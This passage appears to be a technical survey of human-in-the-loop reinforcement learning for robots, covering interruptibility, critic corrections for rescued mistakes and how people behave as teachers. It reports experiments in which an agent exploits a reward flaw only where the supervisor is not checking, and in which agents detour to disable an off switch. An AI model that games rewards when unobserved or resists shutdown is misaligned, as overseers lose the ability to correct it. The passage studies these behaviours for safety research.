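Sarsa: y = r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot executes next.

Q-learning updates its value estimates as if the agent will take its best-rated action next, even if a person is about to prevent it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including any action the person makes it take.

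In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent with a discount rate of 0.5 can stay where it is for 0.9 per step or move to a second state and earn 1 per step. Interruptions occur only in the second state, where they force an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, but Q-learning still learns to move.

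Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. Its target must use a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action that was executed. DDPG's target is already similar because it uses the action the actor would take in the next state.

The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa require several conditions:

- The task has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
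- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.
- Random exploration fades, so that the agent ends up taking its best-rated actions.
- Despite the interruptions, the robot executes every action in every state infinitely often.

The last condition rules out a button that always works. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ approach 1 without reaching it. For example, after n visits to a state, the agent can explore at random with probability c/√n while θ is 1 − c′/√n. If both constants are 1, a press takes effect 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000.

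This schedule satisfies the proof but would be very slow in practice. Suppose there are two actions and the teacher always interrupts with the one the agent prefers. The agent then executes the other action with probability 1/(2n) on visit n. The expected number of these trials grows without limit, but it is only about 5 over the first 10,000 visits and 10 over the first 270 million. On the ramp, each trial could also end in a fall, which the teacher was trying to prevent.

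### Decision problems with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this to other ways of changing an action. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element to an ordinary one:

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. A nudge fits this description, as when the agent proposes a torque of −1.5 and the teacher's press turns it into −0.5. The rule can also depend on the whole policy, for example if a supervisor inspects a network before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that the agent can base its decision on the state, but not on the outcome of the modification.

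Langlois and Everitt show that the standard definitions of the best policy agree in an ordinary decision process but differ when something modifies the agent's actions. Q-learning finds the policy that would be best without modifications, as does a version of Sarsa that uses next actions from the agent's own policy in its updates. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one. Evolution strategies, which try whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward, adapt to every modification that affects the total reward. If a teacher reliably adds 1 to the torque, such a method could learn to propose 0.2 when the right torque is 1.2.

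Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, described the dividing line as whether learning is off-policy or on-policy. However, Sarsa with its own next actions is on-policy and still ignores modifications. For these Q-value methods, whether the agent ignores modifications depends on which next action goes into the target.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses between a simulation and reality, and a random switch sends it to the other one 10% of the time. In either, it can complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns one point more. Honest work earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses 3 points. The last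 column follows from these rewards.

| Learner | Usual choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Sarsa with its own next actions | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, gets aborted | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, gets aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm settled on a single policy across all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's failure arguably preferable, because an agent that gets caught every time reveals the flaw in the reward.

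Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable, though. In a small grid with an off switch, Q-learning left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy took a detour to disable it. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but 90% of its moves then became random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it ignored the random moves, just as it had ignored the interruptions. The other two walked around the bottle.

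The designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to store. If the program stores the action the agent intended before the whisky changed it, the stumbling counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. It seems sensible to store the executed action for changes that will end with training, such as a teacher's corrections, and the intended action for changes that will last, such as those caused by a worn motor.

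### What is left of the guarantee in a deep network

The convergence proofs in both papers on Q-learning and Sarsa apply to a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a continuous task, the agent almost never returns to the same state, so it can't try every action there repeatedly. A neural network also uses the same weights for different states and actions. When it learns that a torque of 1.2 worked well, its estimate for 0.9 usually rises too, even though 0.9 may be the proposal the teacher rejected.

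Even with small tables, an agent's behavior can depart from theory in finite training. In the off-switch grid, Langlois and Everitt used a fixed learning rate because shrinking rates made progress extremely slow. With that rate, individual runs of Sarsa updated with the agent's own next actions switched back and forth between leaving the switch alone and disabling it, although in theory this agent should be indifferent to interruptions.

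Leike and colleagues ran two deep agents, A2C and Rainbow, on a set of safety tasks that included an off switch, and neither did well on the hidden safety scores. Their result is only loosely relevant to the theory, because the switch held the agent in place instead of replacing its action. For a robot that learns with DDPG, the proofs give a good reason to store executed actions and to use the actor's own next action in the target, but they don't guarantee that a few hours of corrections will leave the policy unbiased.

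### How a rescue raises the value of a mistake

Storing the executed action keeps the credit for a rescue away from the proposal it replaced. But the agent also acted before the rescue, and the robot really did execute those actions. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9, the agent makes a mistake, and a person takes over at the next step. The person's first action comes three steps before the action that earns a reward of 1. The discounted return is then

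from the start of the rescue: 0.9³ = 0.729

from the mistake: 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

If the right action would have put the agent on a path worth 0.729, and the mistake would have ended in failure without help, the mistake lowers the unaided agent's return by 0.729. In the recorded data, it seems to lower the return by only 0.073, a tenth as much.

The figure of 0.656 is too high until the agent can perform the recovery itself, at which point it becomes correct. In principle, a target that uses the action the agent would have taken in the state where the person took over should avoid this error. But because the person took over, the critic has little data on where the agent's action would have led, and its estimate may instead reflect the value of the person's nearby action.

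Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, looked for this error in HIL-SERL's critic. They compared its estimates on flawed stretches before a person took over with the discounted reward that followed. The estimates were too high in all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114 on average. This comparison is lenient toward the critic, because the reward that followed includes the person's help.

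Their method, PACT, first locates the flawed stretch. A network trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed, and the program looks for a drop in this estimate before the takeover. It then lowers the critic's targets on that stretch by up to

max(0, Q(s, a_agent) − Q(s, a_human)),

where s is the state in which the person took over. If the critic rates the agent's action there at 0.80 and the person's at 0.73, the target for the last flawed step falls by 0.07. Earlier steps lose less, down to about 5% of that amount, since it is less clear that they caused the trouble. PACT also trains the actor towards the person's first action and away from the one it replaced.

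Average success rose from 58% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to 32%. In an insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the extra training of the actor and 60% without the changed targets. The critic's error therefore seems to matter. PACT's estimates on the flawed stretches were 0.042 to 0.152 below the recorded return. Some gap is right, because the agent should not be credited with the rescue, but nobody knows the true values for a physical robot. The correction also disappears whenever the critic already assigns a higher value to the person's action, even if its value for the mistake is still too high.

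Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, deliberately give rescued trajectories full credit. Their critic learns to predict the recorded return, so it would value the mistake in the example at 0.656. The actor then imitates its own current action or the stored one, whichever the critic rates higher. On a physical robot picking up and inserting a USB plug, the method reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed about five hours to reach 100%.

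Crediting mistakes that a human rescued evidently doesn't prevent fast learning, at least in short tasks that start from 20 demonstrations. The benefit is that useful corrections immediately get high values. But Wang and Wang didn't test the recorded returns separately from the selective imitation, so the speed may come mainly from the imitation.

### A separate value reference

*ReF-HIL* trains a second learner on successful demonstrations, the human part of takeovers that the person carried through to success, and some failed attempts. It leaves out the agent's own steps before a successful takeover, which keeps the agent's mistakes separate from the evidence about good human behaviour. For each state, the learner produces a reference action a_ref and an estimate I(s) of that action's value.

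The main critic then splits its estimate into two parts:

Q(s, a) = B(s) + A(s, a) − A(s, a_ref).

B(s) is the value of the reference action, and the rest is how much better or worse another action is. Leaving aside that the system makes separate estimates for different time horizons, two losses shape these parts:

reference loss = max(0, I(s) − B(s))²

ranking loss = max(0, c + A(s, a_pre) − A(s, a_ref)).

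The reference loss raises B(s) when B(s) is below the reference value, but doesn't lower it when it is above. The ranking loss applies to up to ten agent actions, a_pre, just before a takeover. It pushes the value of each one below that of the reference action by at least c, the penalty for one time step.

Suppose the required margin c is 0.01, the reference value is 0.73, and the main critic values the reference action at 0.50 and the mistake at 0.60. The ranking loss alone could settle at 0.50 for the reference action and 0.49 for the mistake, which still undervalues the reference action. Adding the reference loss raises the reference action towards 0.73, and the mistake must stay at least 0.01 below it. Ordinary training determines how much larger the gap gets. If a person marks a state as unrecoverable, both learners also train towards the value of never succeeding from that state.

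The policy can search for higher-valued actions within what the paper calls a fence, a region around the human's actions. Outside the fence, the critic's estimate falls with the squared distance from the reference action. Inside it, the policy incurs no penalty for differing from the person. In the cable task, adding such a penalty cut the success rate after 70 minutes from 90% to 45%.

The table shows success over 60 attempts per task without human help.

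| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 100% | 87% | 17% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 100% | 77% | 2% |
| Fitting a gear | 95% | 38% | 7% |
| Inserting a plug | 92% | 5% | 0% |
| Routing two cables | 95% | 5% | 0% |

The short training probably explains part of HIL-SERL's low scores. ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, while HIL-SERL had needed 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks in its own tests.

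Without the value guidance, success at cable routing dropped to 47%. That test removed the reference and the ranking together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The fence raised success on the same task by 18 percentage points, but results on the gear task were slightly better without it.

The researchers also compared the critic's estimates with the recorded return along one successful cable-routing run. After five minutes of training, the average error was 0.136 with the value guidance and 0.648 without it, mainly because the unguided critic rated early steps far too low. This supports the claim that critics undervalue good actions. The run contained no takeover, so it provides little evidence about whether critics overvalue mistakes.

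### Q-OIL's bonus for corrected steps

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, raise the value of the correction instead of lowering that of the mistake. They designed the method for people whose corrections are helpful but imperfect, so it treats a correction as a place to explore. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The robot follows its policy, and a person may take over.
2. For every step, the program stores the state, the executed action, the task reward, the next state and a bonus. The bonus is b if the person chose the action and 0 otherwise. Corrected actions also go into a separate buffer.
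3. A task critic trains towards y_task = r + γQ_task(s′, a′), where a′ comes from the current policy.
4. An optimistic critic trains towards y_opt = r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′).
5. The policy changes so as to raise the optimistic critic's estimate. With a small fixed weight of about 0.1, it also learns to make the corrected actions more probable.

The fourth step takes the value of the next state from the task critic, which is trained without bonuses. The bonus therefore affects only the value of the corrected step, not the values of earlier steps.

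The rescue example shows what would happen otherwise. Suppose b is 0.1 and the person takes four actions, the last of which earns the reward. The table assumes that the critics predict the rescue will continue as it did.

| Action | Single critic with bonus | Task critic | Optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, no rescue needed | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Mistake | 0.966 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
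| First action of the rescue | 1.073 | 0.729 | 0.829 |
| Last action of the rescue | 1.100 | 1.000 | 1.100 |

A single critic adds the bonuses from all four corrected steps to the value of the mistake that led to them, so the mistake gets a higher value than the right action. The agent would then learn to make the mistake to collect the bonuses. With two critics, the right action keeps the higher value.

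However, the mistake still gets 0.656 from the task reward. Q-OIL keeps the bonus from making the problem of rescued mistakes worse, but it doesn't remove the credit from the task reward. Some of the bonus can also spread through the network to the states just before a takeover, since they resemble those just after. Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus spreads to similar transitions and consider this useful for exploration.

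### How the bonus fades

The program draws past steps from the buffer at random, so the share of training steps that carry a bonus equals the share of all steps so far that people have corrected. If people correct 2,000 of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 15,000, this share falls from 40% to 10%. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that the optimistic critic approaches the task critic after corrections stop, without a schedule or lasting bias.

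The bonus fades best when the agent adopts the correction. Suppose the buffer holds ten corrected examples of an action in similar states, and the agent then takes that action 90 times without correction. The average bonus for the action falls to a tenth of b. If the agent finds a better action instead, the buffer gains no uncorrected examples of the old one, which keeps its full bonus. The better action then has to beat it by more than b. At the published settings for most experiments, b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, that margin is equivalent to reaching the goal two or three time steps sooner, so the bias is small. The imitation term in the fifth step doesn't fade, because its weight is fixed.

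Q-OIL's experiments used takeovers, but the same bonus could be applied to nudged actions. If a person pressed "more" and raised the torque from 0.4 to 0.9, the agent would receive a bonus for 0.9, even if the right torque was 1.5. As with D-COACH's old targets, this could hold the policy back after it has improved, although here the task reward would counteract that effect.

### Evidence for the bonus

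To test the design, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus b from 0.01 to 0.5 in three simulated robot tasks, with a program in place of the person. Success stayed stable across this range with two critics, but with one critic it fell as the bonus grew. In a simpler test on a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic spread the bonus over all the states the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on the way to its goal.

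Four people then supervised simulated robots in 48 training runs, covering two tasks and six methods. Q-OIL did best, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed.

One person supervised a physical Franka arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. It also had about 90% more successful attempts per thousand steps on average. Each test had only 10 to 20 attempts.

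For the two-armed tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language-action model on 25 demonstrations and then froze it. Q-OIL learned small adjustments to the model's movements. The comparison method, BC+RL, learned adjustments in the same way and also imitated the corrections, but had no bonus. Comparing the two is therefore a fairly direct test of the bonus and its extra critic.

| Task | Measure | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
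|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Full task completed | 0% | 50% |
| | Steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Full task completed | 30% | 70% |
| | Steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods improved on the frozen model at the first stage of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the test tube. They differed at the harder second stage, where Teegavarapu and colleagues suspect the bonus directed exploration to the right place. In the backpack task, the person took control 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with BC+RL.

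The backpack result comes from 30 attempts per method, and 15 successes against none is too large a difference to be luck in the testing. The coffee result comes from only ten attempts per method, so seven successes against three could easily be chance. Luck in training is harder to rule out for both tasks, because the reported takeover counts appear to come from a single training run per method. The bonus also hadn't faded away by the end of these runs, because people had controlled the robot for more than a tenth of the steps in one task and almost a fifth in the other.

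## How people behave as teachers and what their mistakes do

Teegavarapu and colleagues first measured how good people's corrections are, which is why Q-OIL uses a correction as a hint about where to explore. Eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse at any time. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

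The researchers trained a separate reference agent for each task and used its critic to judge the takeovers. The critic's value V*(s) estimates the return if the reference agent continues from state s. Since the only reward comes at the end of the task, V* mostly measures how close the robot is to finishing.

### When people step in

Most simulated teachers, including the one in the PPMP experiments, react to single actions. People apparently do not, because the robot's actions looked almost equally good in states where someone intervened and in other states. But recent progress, the change in value over the last k steps, V*(s_t) − V*(s_(t−k)), was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and every task.

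Both findings can hold, for example when a robot hand hovers beside a can. Each small movement is nearly as good as the best one because it wastes only one time step. But after 30 such movements the hand still hasn't grasped the can, and the person loses patience.

According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers also told them to do this, the finding partly reflects that instruction. The finding also may not apply to button presses. These participants could help only by taking over, which takes effort, so they had a reason to wait. Someone with a "less" button might well press it at the first bad movement.

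The corrections were mediocre. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would be 50%. Teegavarapu and colleagues also converted the values into steps to the goal. After a person's correction, the goal was on average 3.16 times as many steps away as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations by people.

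The score for a whole takeover is the number of steps closer to the goal the robot got, divided by the number of steps the person was in control. A takeover that lasts 20 steps and brings the robot 10 steps closer to the goal scores 0.5. About 83% of takeovers scored below 1, and 30% scored below 0, meaning the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

People probably did better than these numbers indicate. The person and the robot often favoured different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right, and each solution succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. A critic trained mostly on grasps from the left may undervalue a good grasp from the right. But the disagreement is still a problem for an agent that copies corrections, because it ends up learning half of each solution.

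### A simulated teacher that waits for a stall

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding about progress into a simulated teacher. At each time step, it intervenes with probability

α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_(t−k)) < δ, and β otherwise.

They set α and β from how often people had intervened. They tried values of the window k from 1 to 32 steps and chose the k and δ that best predicted people's interventions, using the same values for every participant and task. The table compares the model with two alternatives on held-out data.

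| Simulated teacher | Share of its interventions that match a person's | Share of people's interventions it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes at random, as often as people do | 8% | 8% |
| Reacts to poor single actions | 11% | 45% |
| Reacts to stalled progress | 18% | 61% |

The progress model is the best of the three, but it predicts individual decisions poorly. More than four in five of the interventions it predicts are at moments when the real person did not intervene.

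The progress model did better at predicting which learning algorithm works best with people. The researchers ranked six algorithms by their final success rate in the 48 runs that four people supervised, then repeated the experiment with each simulated teacher. The progress model produced the same ranking as the human teachers, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two models changed the order. HIL-SERL looked better when interventions came at random, and HG-DAgger looked better when the teacher reacted to single bad actions. So a researcher who compares algorithms in simulation can pick the wrong one just because of how the simulated teacher decides when to step in.

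The perfect correlation is limited evidence because it covers only six items. Two of them were versions of Q-OIL, and HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn with people, so their relative order means little. The model also requires V*, and therefore an agent that can already do the task, so it can be used for a benchmark but not for a new task.

### Late, patchy and temporary feedback

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) simulated a teacher with other human weaknesses. The teacher's feedback is only "good" or "bad", arrives late, is often missing, and eventually stops. They tested this teacher in an 8-by-8 maze and a small taxi game, both with a handful of discrete actions.

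The feedback arrived at once 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. Suppose the agent assumes that every signal refers to its latest action. Each action then gets the verdict meant for the previous action twice as often as its own. The remedy, which comes from Deep TAMER, is to attach each signal f to several recent actions, in this case three. The feedback model H learns by minimising

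loss = Σ (H(s, a) − f)²,

where the sum runs over those three states and actions. Whenever the teacher comments on an action, that action now always gets its own verdict. If the teacher comments on everything, it also gets two verdicts meant for its neighbours on average. This does no harm while the agent is doing steadily well or steadily badly. If good and bad actions alternate, the labels partly cancel and H learns slowly.

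DQN-TAMER uses this feedback model for action biasing, alongside Q-values learned from the task's reward. The feedback's weight shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

When feedback was prompt, adding it to the reward helped a standard deep Q-network in the maze, but this benefit disappeared with the delay. When the teacher left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving because it had nothing else to learn from, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the reward. Arakawa and colleagues also had a small wheeled robot learn a physical maze from a person's facial expressions. A camera program counted a happy expression as "good" and expressions such as anger or sadness as "bad". It mistook one for the other about 15% of the time, and the robot still learned the maze, although this was a demonstration without a comparison.

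Assuming that feedback arrives at most two steps late works for a maze but not for a robot that acts many times a second. In Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, people took about 660 milliseconds to respond when a simulated robot arm changed position. The agent acted about 30 times a second, so it had taken about 20 actions by then, and attaching the feedback to all of them makes it much less precise.

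For the pendulum, a late press can be worse than a blurred one. With the simulator's usual settings, a gentle swing from one side to the other takes about 0.8 seconds. To build up speed, the torque should point the way the pendulum is moving, so it should reverse at the end of each swing. A press that comes 0.66 seconds late will usually arrive after that reversal. PPMP applies the press to the torque at the moment it arrives, so "more" then brakes the swing it was meant to boost. A program that gives feedback instantly doesn't have this problem. People can avoid it by learning the rhythm and pressing early, or the designer can slow the simulation down.

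### Suggesting an action or judging one

Lateness may also explain a large gap between two kinds of advice. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked 20 students with no background in machine learning to help an agent with Mountain Car. They first told everyone the solution, which is to accelerate in one direction until the car stops, then turn round. Ten students gave evaluative advice by agreeing or disagreeing with the agent's last action, which raised or lowered its reward by 1. The other ten gave informative advice by pressing "left" or "right", and the agent did as they asked. Everyone had half a second per step to respond but could adjust that time, and they could stop when they got tired of helping or thought the agent had learned.

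The students who suggested actions helped on more than twice as many steps as those who gave evaluations. They also responded to almost twice the share of their opportunities, though with so few people this difference could be chance (p = 0.11). The clearest difference was in accuracy, with advice right almost twice as often as evaluations. Since advice can't be right more than 100% of the time, the evaluations can't have been right much more than half the time. That is about what guessing would achieve, even though the people giving the evaluations knew the solution.

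Bignold and colleagues suspect that people gave their evaluations too late. An untrained agent picks its actions almost at random, so an evaluation that arrives one step late is often applied to a different action. A late suggestion to go left usually does no harm, because left is mostly the correct action in the next state too. The pattern of errors fits this explanation: suggestions were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the correct action changes, while errors in the evaluations were spread throughout.

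The experiment didn't include relative corrections such as "more." If the agent's torque changes smoothly, a delay should do less harm to a "more" than to a "good," because the next torque is probably too low as well. Jumpy exploration noise would remove this advantage, because "more" only makes sense relative to the torque the teacher was looking at.

On average, 66% of the evaluations were positive, and every student's share was at least 57%. Because of this bias towards praise, agents that treat feedback as reward can gain reward by going in circles.

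### Giving feedback with the other hand busy

Many people who teach robots are doing another task at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski had 13 people control and train a simulated humanoid robot simultaneously. The robot's right arm bent and straightened on a fixed schedule, and the agent had to make the left arm mirror it. Each person wore an armband that sensed muscle activity, and flexed their right wrist whenever the robot's right arm bent. The armband's signal showed the agent what the robot's right arm was doing. The person pressed keys with their left hand to give reward (+1) or punishment (−0.5), which the program added to the task's reward. Each person also did the controlling and the training separately.

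The paper's abstract suggests that people gave less feedback when they also had to control the robot. The individual results are in that direction, but there was no significant difference in the number of signals, how accurately people flexed, or how well the agent learned. The learning result is weak evidence about the value of feedback, because the agent did just as well when people gave none.

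When the robot's right arm started to move, people attended to their wrist and gave less feedback. They tended to wait until the robot had settled before commenting, so the gaps came during the movements, when a learner might need the most help. The simulated teacher in DQN-TAMER doesn't reproduce this pattern because its silences are random. Neither does the one Mathewson and Pilarski used for comparison, which commented on a random 10% of steps.

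People also differed a lot in how much feedback they gave. Some gave more than 400 signals over the 10,400 steps, while others gave far fewer, and those who gave more tended to end up with better agents. A method that needs feedback on a tenth of all steps may therefore work only for some people.

### Random slips and steady errors

Researchers usually test how an algorithm copes with a bad teacher by taking a good simulated teacher and flipping a fixed share of its signals at random. In such tests, D-COACH failed once more than 10% of corrections were wrong, while PPMP's performance hardly dropped. The test is useful, but random mistakes are easy to average out. If a teacher presses a button nine times in similar states and each press has an 80% chance of being right, most of the presses will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

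Another teacher might also be right 80% of the time overall but always wrong in a fifth of the states, perhaps because they misunderstand how to brake near the top. In those states all nine presses are wrong, and asking for more would only add wrong labels. A feedback model trained on them will reproduce the mistake with confidence, and a formula that treats each label as independent evidence won't correct it. The agent can discover the error only from a source other than the teacher, such as the task's reward.

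Some real mistakes are closer to the second kind. Bignold and colleagues' students were least accurate at suggesting actions where the right action changes, although the errors in the evaluations showed no such pattern. Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants kept steering towards their own preferred solution. Teegavarapu and colleagues also simulated low-quality human corrections with a half-trained policy that succeeded 50% to 70% of the time. Its mistakes are consistent, but they may differ from a person's. When the simulated corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and imitation did well. As the corrections got worse, Q-OIL outperformed the other methods.

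Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, tested both kinds of error in a simulated robot that wipes a table. The task had 53 states and seven actions, and a bad move, such as wiping where a cup stands, ended the attempt with a penalty. A trained program suggested actions on 25% of the steps. When its errors were random, advice that was right 75% of the time gave no significant gain over learning alone, while advice that was right 95% of the time was nearly as good as perfect advice. At 75%, giving more advice slightly lowered the reward. This is partly because one wrong suggestion could end an attempt, so 75% might be enough in a more forgiving task.

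Cruz and colleagues also compared teachers with different experience. One program nearly always took the shorter of two routes to a clean table and earned the most reward, about 0.11 per attempt. Another had practised both routes evenly and earned almost nothing on average, but its pupils learned faster and collected more reward. The first program had never visited some of the states on the longer route, so its advice was worthless whenever a pupil reached them. The same problem could affect other simulated teachers, because researchers usually build them from the best policy they have, and that policy may have little experience of the unusual states where beginners spend their time.

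Experiments with people would settle many of these questions, but researchers often don't run them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare examples of behaviour. According to the review, researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with anyone but themselves. The review doesn't cover corrective methods, but some of those have the same weakness. In MacGlashan and colleagues' robot tests, for instance, one of the researchers trained the robot, and the CueLearner team labelled their own data.

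Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate recorded clips of simulated robots. Participants chose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some gave a particular grade only once. They often gave different grades to clips that had earned similar rewards, which a simulated rater never does. Still, agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. So simulation isn't always misleading, at least for ratings that people give at their own pace.

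### Whether teachers can tell that their feedback helped

Teachers might correct their mistakes if they could see that their advice had made the agent worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people notice. The 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and marked what it should have done differently. The program then picked, from a set of pretrained policies, the one that agreed best with all the corrections so far. In most groups, participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They did this five times.

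Updates often failed even though people meant well. In a group where the program adopted every update automatically, 74% of updates improved performance on the board the person had just corrected, but only 65% improved average performance across 18 boards.

Participants who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected were good at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. But when an update hadn't helped overall, they made the right choice in only 42% of cases, worse than guessing, because they tended to assume that their feedback had worked. Another group saw the policies on a board where the two scored very differently, and made the right choice in 73% of such cases. People still felt that the board they had corrected showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent.

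A teacher who presses "more" and sees the pendulum speed up is in much the same position as the first group, because the evidence comes from the state they were already looking at and it looks like success. PPMP's human teachers seem to have made a similar mistake in Mountain Car by taking one early success to mean that the agent had finished learning.

The remedy is harder to apply to a robot. To find the revealing board, Solomon and colleagues had to score both policies in many situations, which requires a simulator and a reward that captures what the person wants. Their updates also switched between whole policies that behaved in visibly different ways, whereas a few minutes of training on corrections may change a network in ways that are much harder to see.

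### Workload, frustration and the sense of control

Rating clips is easy. Kharyal and colleagues' participants rated their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, and reported only slight mental demand and little time pressure. But they could take their time, and no robot was at risk of a collision. Supervising a live agent is harder. The driving students rated the concentration required by constant supervision at 4.5 or more out of 5.

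Frustration seems to depend heavily on how the agent responds. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, people trained one agent with spoken advice that it visibly followed and another with policy shaping, then rated both. They found the first agent less frustrating, clearer, more intelligent and quicker to use their input. They gave both agents about the same amount of input, so less work doesn't explain the difference. The first agent also learned faster and earned more reward, which may have improved its ratings.

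Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Effect of Interaction Design on the Human Experience with Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, studied such differences more broadly. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, summarise their finding that the way people interact with an agent greatly affects how frustrated they get and how intelligent they think it is. Teachers were more satisfied when the agent responded quickly and did what they advised. In their slides for *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (2018), Feigh and Krening argue that researchers should use such findings to design an algorithm, not just measure people's experience once it is finished.

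These questionnaires measure something close to a sense of control. Students in Bignold and colleagues' study rated how well the agent followed their advice. Those who suggested actions gave higher ratings than those who judged the agent's actions, though the difference may again be due to chance (p = 0.11). Higher ratings were reasonable, because the agent carried out every suggested action, whereas a judgment only slightly changed its reward.

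Teachers who give poor advice would probably be happiest with an agent that always obeys, but they would get the worst results from it. Cruz and colleagues varied how often the agent followed advice. When the advice was perfect, always following it worked best, though an agent that followed a quarter of it still did much better than one learning alone. When most of the advice was wrong, an agent that ignored three quarters of it did far better than one that always obeyed.
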